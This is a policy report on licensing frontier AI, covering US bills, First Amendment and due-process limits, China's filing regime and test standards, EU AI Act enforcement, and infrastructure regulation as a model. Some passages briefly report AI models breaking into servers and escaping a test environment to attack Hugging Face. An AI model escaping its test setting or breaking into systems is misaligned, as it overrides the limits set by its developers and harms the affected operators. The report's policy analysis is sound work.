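Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. None of these bills had become law by then, and all of them will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. The House has been slow to take up AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends, but it was still in committee at the end of November.

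The fiercest argument is about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed the provision at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies want a single set of rules, and the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's estimate that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 deserves less weight, because it depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI.

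On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the Act does, but would override weaker ones. Illinois could keep any audit requirements that go beyond the federal ones. The original text would probably have blocked the state's audits before the first began.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a federal floor.

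Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so they could pass any of these through the House on their own, but not over a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Ending debate in the Senate also normally takes 60 votes. A power to suspend models may attract some of those Republicans, since Moran and Obernolte have already backed one, but a floor that leaves the strictest state laws in force is likely to attract fewer.

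### Constitutional limits

Even if Congress gave an agency clear power to license models, courts might strike down parts of the law. The First Amendment makes them especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech or publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. To stop a developer from publishing dangerous model weights, the government would probably rely on the 1979 case, and the developer would point out that the government had dropped it.

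All this assumes that a model is speech, which no higher court has decided. Judges in the encryption cases of the 1990s treated source code as expression. Model weights are harder to classify, because researchers publish them to share knowledge but no person can read them. A developer can argue that training a model to prefer some answers over others expresses the developer's view through those answers. But nobody at the company chooses or even sees a particular answer. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

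The First Amendment claim is strongest for a developer that wants to publish weights and weakest for an agent that breaks into a server, which almost anyone would consider conduct rather than speech. If the leaks are right, the federal framework exempts the developers with the best First Amendment case and reviews models for hacking ability, which has the least to do with expression. Both choices make the framework easier to defend, though that may be luck.

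If courts treated release as speech, the review procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, then either approve a film or go to court and prove that they could ban it. Anthropic's draft comes close to this. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary also bears the burden of proof, but the suspension starts first, and the developer has to request the hearing and bring the lawsuit. In 1988 the Court struck down a city's rules that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks almost at will. It reasoned that publishers might censor themselves to please him, and that without standards nobody could prove he was biased. Conner raises much the same concern about secret demands over a model's politics.

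Courts can review a government scheme even if it is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission had advised distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court found that the distributors were not really free to ignore the advice. It repeated in 2024 that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. A developer would still have to show that officials had threatened it rather than just made a request, and it would have to sue the agencies whose goodwill it needs for its next launch.

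The administration's authority could be challenged even if models are not speech. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. Just Security argued in June that the order invoked no statute that could support compulsory permits and that courts would immediately block any attempt to require them. That prediction may not hold for an informal system, because a judge has nothing to block if a company agrees to wait. Some judges also think the major questions doctrine applies less strongly to national security. A statute authorizing review would remove the objection about authority, but not the one about speech.

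Due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property, would apply to any suspension. In the closest precedent, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up several wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon in 2012 on national security grounds. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls should have had notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June and, by its own account, received only verbal evidence. In a true emergency the government may act before hearing the company, but it cannot put off the hearing indefinitely. The classified benchmark makes a fair hearing harder, because a model's score on it may be the main reason for stopping the model, and *Ralls* entitles a company only to unclassified evidence.

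## Market access in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have published their rules for launching general-purpose models, while the United States has kept its framework secret. In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before offering it to the public. In the EU, a company can launch a model without permission, but the European Commission can examine the model afterwards and order it off the market.

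### Who must file in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English translation in AGORA) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must undergo the assessment and file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the ChinaTalk newsletter, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that officials apply this phrase to practically all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

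A company or university may develop and use a model without filing if it does not offer the model to the mainland public. Mondaq's business guide *企业AI备案了吗？* gives the example of a question-answering tool that only employees can use. Services offered only abroad also fall outside the Measures, but export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would cover some of them, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*.

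In China, a company that builds a product on someone else's filed model registers with the local cyberspace office, which is a shorter procedure than filing. If the company runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public, it normally has to file. Fine-tuning a filed model can also require a filing, but China has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to define how much fine-tuning triggers that requirement.

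The rules also apply to foreign services, and if one breaks them the regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which would include blocking it. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools across this register and an older one in April 2025, of which foreign companies had registered about 19 (0.5%).

### From application to filing number

Since 2022, China has required companies to register their recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launching a service. Generative services must now complete both this filing and a second, much harder one, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, together call a "dual filing" requirement. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the older filing is largely a formality.

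For large-model filing, the more demanding procedure, the company applies to its provincial cyberspace office. It submits a report on its security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also sets up test accounts so that officials, or possibly their contractors, can try the model before its public release. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains that the provincial office forwards the application to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number for each service it accepts.

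Bit Wise's account is based on interviews from April to June 2024. The lawyers said the procedure kept changing, and they disagreed about some details, such as how much testing the provincial offices do themselves. No applicant formally fails, because a company whose model falls short can always adjust it and try again. The regulator publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

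Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators were treating registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan. Officials see the model before launch and can keep it off the market by not accepting the filing, so for a public chatbot the filing works as a licence.

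### The questions a model must answer

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the checks in detail since November 2025. It covers 31 risks, which are listed in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

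The checks begin with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must sample the data again after collection. In the standard's suggested assessment, people then review at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

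To test the model's answers, the company compiles at least 2,000 questions and updates them every month. At least 50 questions must address each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 must address each of the other 14 risks. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software does the same. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

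Two more question banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and at most 5% of the questions it should answer. The latter cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

A sample of 1,000 questions measures the overall pass rate well. If the true rate is p and the sample has n questions, the measured rate typically differs from the true one by about

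√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a true rate of 90%, this is slightly less than one percentage point. But the standard does not set a separate pass mark for each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a model could fail all 50 and still give acceptable answers to 97.5% of the bank. An authority might accept that for offensive remarks, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

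CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Some of those companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

### What China's numbers show

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 applications built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator therefore accepted about 50 filings a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

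Estimates of the waiting time vary. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions gives three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration. Both sources have reasons to skew their figures, officials towards a quick process and consultancies towards a difficult one, so the figures support only a rough estimate of a few months.

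China has shown that a government can check large numbers of AI services before launch without halting the industry. It does this by dividing the work among provincial offices, having companies test themselves first and giving products built on filed models a simpler procedure. Even so, one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough checks for only the riskiest models. An authority that licensed only frontier models would receive far fewer applications, but a bank of 2,000 test questions would not be enough to decide them.

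Many companies also launch without filing. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against abuses of AI, and missing filings and registrations were among its first targets. Mondaq reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase, over six times the number of services and applications that had completed either procedure by October. The total includes other violations, so it is not a count of products that had failed to file. App stores may also start checking for filings. In November Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations about generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

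The tests mainly cover what a model says. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the Chinese standards reflect leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The 31 risks do not specifically include breaking into computer networks, helping to build biological weapons or escaping from a test environment. An assessor could count some dangerous instructions as illegal content, but would learn little about what the model can do with tools. The standard does require companies to look for backdoors and keep training systems separate from those that serve customers.

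China does not require a filing for internal use, so a Chinese developer could have run a test like OpenAI's Hugging Face test without first showing the model to the regulator.

### Launching in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission if it expects its model to pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission keeps a public list of models with "systemic risk", those that could cause large-scale harm. The developer can launch without waiting for an answer, so notification is a form of registration.

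All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of any model with systemic risk must also simulate attacks on it, reduce the risks they find, report incidents and secure the model.

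The Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety chapter sets out in advance which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. It then writes a report on each model with systemic risk and normally submits it by launch to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

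The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million.

The Commission usually begins by asking for documents. If the documents are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand API access or the source code. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer binding commitments instead, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

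### High-risk systems and the CE mark

The EU does require checks before sale for systems that the AI Act calls high-risk. These are products with a particular sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, assessing credit or controlling a medical device. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, that company, not the model's developer, must show that the tool is fit for recruitment.

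The maker has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, and make sure people can oversee the system. It then puts the system through a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and attaches the CE mark. For most sensitive uses, the maker does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems, along with many medical devices and other products already subject to outside certification, need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, and this certificate works as a licence. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

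Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws.

### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

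In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models that summer. It only requested information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had neither found a violation nor imposed a penalty.

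On 6 November, the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission could also open investigations, but as of early December no fine or market restriction under these powers was publicly known.

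Virkkunen said the Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts. The Act requires testing by state-of-the-art methods, but a developer may do this internally. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed the Code could dispute her description.

The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applied at all. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and their argument is strong for the unreleased research model behind most of that attack. The Commission has a stronger case for asking how the two companies test and monitor the models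 they already sell in Europe.

On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the limits for breaches of the general-purpose model rules. The Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services.

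### The two systems compared

| | China: public generative AI services | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The company files and waits for acceptance | The developer notifies and may launch; the Commission can step in later | The maker completes an assessment before sale |
| Subject of the tests | Prohibited content in answers and training data | Dangerous abilities and the developer's safeguards | Fitness for a particular use |
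| Who tests | The company, then officials or their contractors | The developer; the Commission if it chooses | The maker or a notified body |
| Wait for approval | Roughly two to six months | None | None if the maker assesses itself; otherwise the time the notified body needs |
| After release | Correction orders and suspension | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Correction, withdrawal or recall |

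The EU rules more directly address the dangers that have worried American officials than the Chinese rules do. But if a developer underestimates its model's ability to break into networks, the Commission may discover the mistake only after customers are using the model. A Chinese regulator sees the model earlier but could miss the same ability because it is looking for something else. Advocates of frontier licensing want an authority to check for dangerous abilities before launch, which neither system requires.

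The Chinese regulator also stays involved after launch. Companies must monitor what users type, reassess the model themselves after important updates and correct it if it produces illegal content. If a company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. Suspending a widely used model in China, or withdrawing one in the EU, would disrupt the products that other companies have built on it, so both authorities may be reluctant to take that step.

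Neither Chinese regulators nor the European Commission can recall published weights, but Chinese regulators keep some control over how companies use them, because each company that runs an unfiled open-weight model for the mainland public normally has to file its own service. In the EU, a company that offers an open-weight model without substantially modifying it generally does not take on the original developer's duties, so the Commission would have to rely on the rules for particular uses.

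## What rules for critical infrastructure suggest

Frontier models depend on large data centers full of valuable equipment, and governments have regulated dangerous or indispensable facilities for decades. Under U.S. law, infrastructure is critical if losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

Four American regimes are useful models for AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the power grid, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Until 2023, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered sites holding dangerous chemicals. The Select Agent Program covers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins.

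| Regime | What needs registration or approval | How duties are graded | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid companies register, but need no approval for each system | Low, medium or high impact on the grid | Six regional bodies, under NERC and a federal commission |
| Nuclear power | Building and running a reactor; each person who operates its controls | By the importance of the equipment to safety | The NRC, with inspectors stationed at each plant |
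| Chemicals (to 2023) | A security plan for each high-risk site | Four risk tiers | Federal inspectors |
| Pathogens | Each laboratory and each person with access | Stricter rules for the most dangerous agents | Two federal agencies; the FBI checks people |

### The power grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts them with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a risk but cannot write the standard itself. *The Lighthouse*, a guide from the regional body ReliabilityFirst, explains that companies must follow the standards that apply to them and undergo audits, and that they may have to pay penalties.

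A grid company sorts its computer systems into three classes by the damage their failure or misuse could do. FERC approved these classes in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013). The control centre for a large region is high impact. A system shared by a power plant's generators is usually medium impact if it could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. Everything else on the main grid is low impact and needs much less protection.

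NERC's rules direct effort to the systems whose loss would matter most, but an attacker could do serious damage by compromising many low-impact systems at once. NERC has gradually added duties for the owners of low-impact systems. Since April 2026 they have had to do more to control suppliers' remote access, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* (2026).

For years, most of the new violations that NERC records have been of its cybersecurity rules, and companies report most of these themselves. In the largest well-known case, NERC fined a utility $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations. Press reports identified the utility as Duke Energy. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, and blamed weak involvement by management. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation and came to about 0.04% of Duke's annual revenue.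 NERC could have imposed much more, since the statute allows up to $1 million a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation.

Many violations concern late reviews or missing records, so it is hard to tell from the totals how secure the grid is. A company can also follow the rules and remain exposed for weeks, because the standards let it check for software patches every 35 days and then take up to 35 more to install a patch or plan another remedy. With help from an AI model, an attacker might exploit the flaw within hours.

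New standards take much longer. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to require monitoring inside companies' networks, because defences at the edge do not stop an intruder who is already inside. Reliamag reports that the standard took effect in September 2025 and that companies have until September 2030 to comply fully. But NERC can work faster under a short deadline. After gunmen damaged a Californian substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical attacks and approved it within the year.

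### Nuclear power

A company may not build or run a commercial reactor without approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for one combined licence. The people at the reactor's controls also need personal licences. An operating licence initially lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can change the licence's conditions.

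Approval of nuclear reactors is slow and expensive. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for combined licences in 2008 and received them in 2012. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing to apply for approval of a design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale was already seeking approval for a more powerful version. AI developers replace their models too often for an authority to review each one in this way. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, which is still longer than some frontier models stay in use.

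The NRC's cybersecurity rule is closer to what an AI data centre would need. In January 2003 a computer worm reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down. The rule, 10 CFR 73.54, was issued in 2009 and requires plants to protect the digital systems that matter for safety, security and emergency response against attacks up to a level the NRC defines. The operator submits a plan, and once the NRC approves it, following the plan becomes a condition of the licence. Plants commonly put a one-way device between critical systems and the office network, which lets data out but blocks incoming commands. Most plants did not complete their programmes until about 2017.

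Nuclear operators must also report near misses. They have to tell the NRC within an hour about a cyberattack that impaired certain safety or security functions, and within four hours about one that could have. California's AI law largely leaves out such near misses.

At least two NRC inspectors normally work full-time at each nuclear plant, with free access to the site. They may stay for seven years at most, partly so that they do not grow too close to the staff they inspect. They can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of metal to contain the pressure. The operator had given the NRC misleading information about its earlier inspections. The agency had suspected cracking at the plant and considered ordering an early shutdown, but agreed to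 let the reactor run for several more weeks. Inspectors need accurate information, and their agency must be willing to halt a profitable operation on incomplete evidence.

The industry pays for most of this supervision. Applicants pay for the hours the NRC spends on their applications, and licensees pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Congress still sets the NRC's budget, but the fees let the agency employ specialists with little general tax money.

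### Chemical sites

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006 to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the places that store them. Sites had to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department decided which sites were high-risk, placed each of those in one of four tiers and reviewed their security plans. Operators could choose their own security measures as long as they met 18 performance standards. They also had to check the backgrounds of people with access to sensitive areas and, in most cases, have them screened against the government's terrorist watch list.

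The programme started badly. In 2013 federal auditors estimated that reviewing about 3,100 plans would take another seven to nine years. In April that year a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caused an explosion that killed 15 people. The owner held enough ammonium nitrate that it should have reported to the department, but it had not, and the department did not know the site existed. An AI authority that relied on developers to report their own data centres would have the same weakness.

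The department later sped up its reviews. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* cites the department's finding that sites had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the programme. The figure doesn't show whether any attacks were prevented, but it suggests that operators did more than file plans.

The programme ended because Congress failed to renew it. According to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, lawmakers from both parties had extended it four times. The compliance company 3E reported that the House voted 409 to 1 on 25 July 2023 to extend it for another two years. The Senate left for its summer break without voting, and the authority expired that week. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*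 records that some members doubted the programme's effectiveness and objected to its cost and its overlap with other rules.

After the programme lapsed, CISA, which ran it, could no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to the agency's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. The roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Checks against the terrorist watch list also stopped, and CISA's director warned in Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that the risk grew every day. The lapse also stopped CISA's work on stricter physical and cyber standards. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

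CISA still held the confidential information that sites had submitted after its authority to use it lapsed. In January 2024 hackers broke into the system where CISA kept chemical inventories, security plans and the personal details of vetted staff. CISA found no evidence that they took any of it. An AI authority would hold similar information about where developers store model weights and how they guard them.

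An expiry date on an AI law would make Congress reconsider rules that had become outdated, but the law could lapse even when nearly everyone in one chamber supported it. Congress could instead require regular reviews of the rules and leave the authority itself in place until it votes to repeal it.

### Dangerous pathogens

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and the following year Congress strengthened controls on organisations that hold such material. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture now jointly run the Select Agent Program, under which a laboratory must register, name the agents it will hold and the people who will have access to them, and keep records of its stocks. Inspectors visit before they approve a registration, which lasts at most three years.

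The FBI separately checks each person. The law bars people in certain categories, including those with serious criminal convictions. It also bars citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Other foreigners can qualify. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models initially excluded foreign employees from every country.

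A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, created a Tier 1 category for the biological agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse. The order also mentions concern that costly and poorly coordinated rules could discourage research. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, then continue to watch for warning signs. Limiting the strictest checks to a few agents keeps costs down for laboratories that don't handle them.

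The Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections in 2024, slightly fewer than one for each of the roughly 230 organisations registered in recent years. It issued all 197 of that year's final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days, so close inspection need not mean long waits for the results. It denied 18 people access in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). The low number may mean that the checks discourage unsuitable people from applying, or that the checks rarely detect them.

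Background checks do little against a trusted person who becomes dangerous later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before any trial and a scientific panel found the laboratory evidence inconclusive.

A registered laboratory can also do harm by accident. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent out live anthrax because its staff believed radiation had killed it. Nearly 200 laboratories received some. The staff had tested for survivors, but their samples were too small to detect them reliably. Tests of an AI model's safeguards can likewise miss failures if they cover too few cases.

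The programme covers only the agents on its list. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) discusses it alongside general safety guidelines and the National Institutes of Health's rules on genetic research, which apply mainly to institutions the agency funds. A private laboratory working with an unlisted pathogen may therefore face few federal requirements.

### A licence for the data centre

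Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like critical infrastructure. A site that can train a frontier model is expensive, hard to hide, and draws so much power that a utility has to plan for it. Data centres already affect the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led dozens of them to switch to their own supplies almost at once, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

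An authority could use electricity demand to find the sites. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) reports that the Senate passed a bill by 62 votes to 33 that would make data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts pay more towards the grid. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, such a site could run

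20,000,000 / 1,400 ≈ 14,300 chips.

At half their peak speed, these would take

10^26 / (14,300 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 164 days, to reach the American threshold for a frontier model. A threshold of 20 megawatts would therefore catch most sites capable of such a run, though it would need to fall as chips became more efficient.

Power use cannot show what a data centre is computing, and outsiders often do not know how much power a site uses. A data centre in Akron, Ohio, can draw enough electricity for 63,000 homes, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*, but an engineer told Congress that very few operators disclose their energy use. The authority would need to get the figures from utilities, then inspect sites to find out which hold frontier models.

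A licensing scheme could set each site's duties according to the most dangerous model it holds. A site that runs small models for customers would only have to register. One that stores the unreleased weights of a leading model would need approval for a security plan, perhaps based on RAND's security levels. Copying a new model to a site could immediately change its duties, so the developer would need permission first.

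The government could vet everyone with direct access to model weights, as it already vets people with access to pathogens under the Select Agent Program. It could repeat the checks every few years and would not need to vet a developer's whole staff. In RAND's example, at most 100 people at a developer can run their own code on the weights, far fewer than the government already vets for access to pathogens.

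Permanent inspectors would also be affordable. Suppose 30 sites each had two, at $500,000 per person a year:

30 × 2 × $500,000 = $30 million.

This is three times CAISI's budget, but only $1 million per site. Developers could pay it as an annual fee. The inspectors could read monitoring logs and talk to the staff who run tests. An inspector at OpenAI might have asked why the test continued after the alert in June.

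A licence for data centres suits the largest training runs and the storage of the most valuable weights. It would do nothing about weights that are already public or models small enough to train elsewhere.

### Proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the president to add it. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services. The paper applies four tests that CISA has proposed: whether AI is a coherent sector, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave its risks unmanaged, and whether coordination would help.

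The government considered adding space systems and the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure added neither. Officials thought space was already part of many other sectors. The same objection applies to AI, which hospitals, banks and utilities all use. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no comparable regulator, and that a fault in one developer's model could spread to everything built on it.

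Designation alone would not require a licence. The president would name a lead agency, which would assess risks, share intelligence and work with companies on security standards. Congress would generally have to pass a law to make those standards enforceable. The group also wants Congress to order audits of data centres' physical, cyber and staff security.

The clearest legal duty would come from a 2022 law that will require covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, once CISA's rules take effect. The law concerns attacks that a company suffers, so in the Hugging Face case it would fit the victim better than OpenAI. A rule for AI would need to cover both.

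Officials might also struggle to agree on a lead agency. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* quotes a former homeland security official, Matt Hayden, who expects a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have led much of AI policy. The advocacy group favours CISA, but *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) found that the White House had left CISA out of the task force. Experts told Geller that this could hinder work with the companies that run power and water systems. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2024 that agencies' first assessments of AI risks to their sectors did not fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do.

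CISA may be able to act without a new sector. Hayden says its director can add individual companies to existing sectors. In July 2026, CISA also set up councils under a programme called ANCHOR-CI to bring together government and industry. But *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the councils as advisory and authorised for an initial two years, so they are a forum for cooperation and do not regulate.

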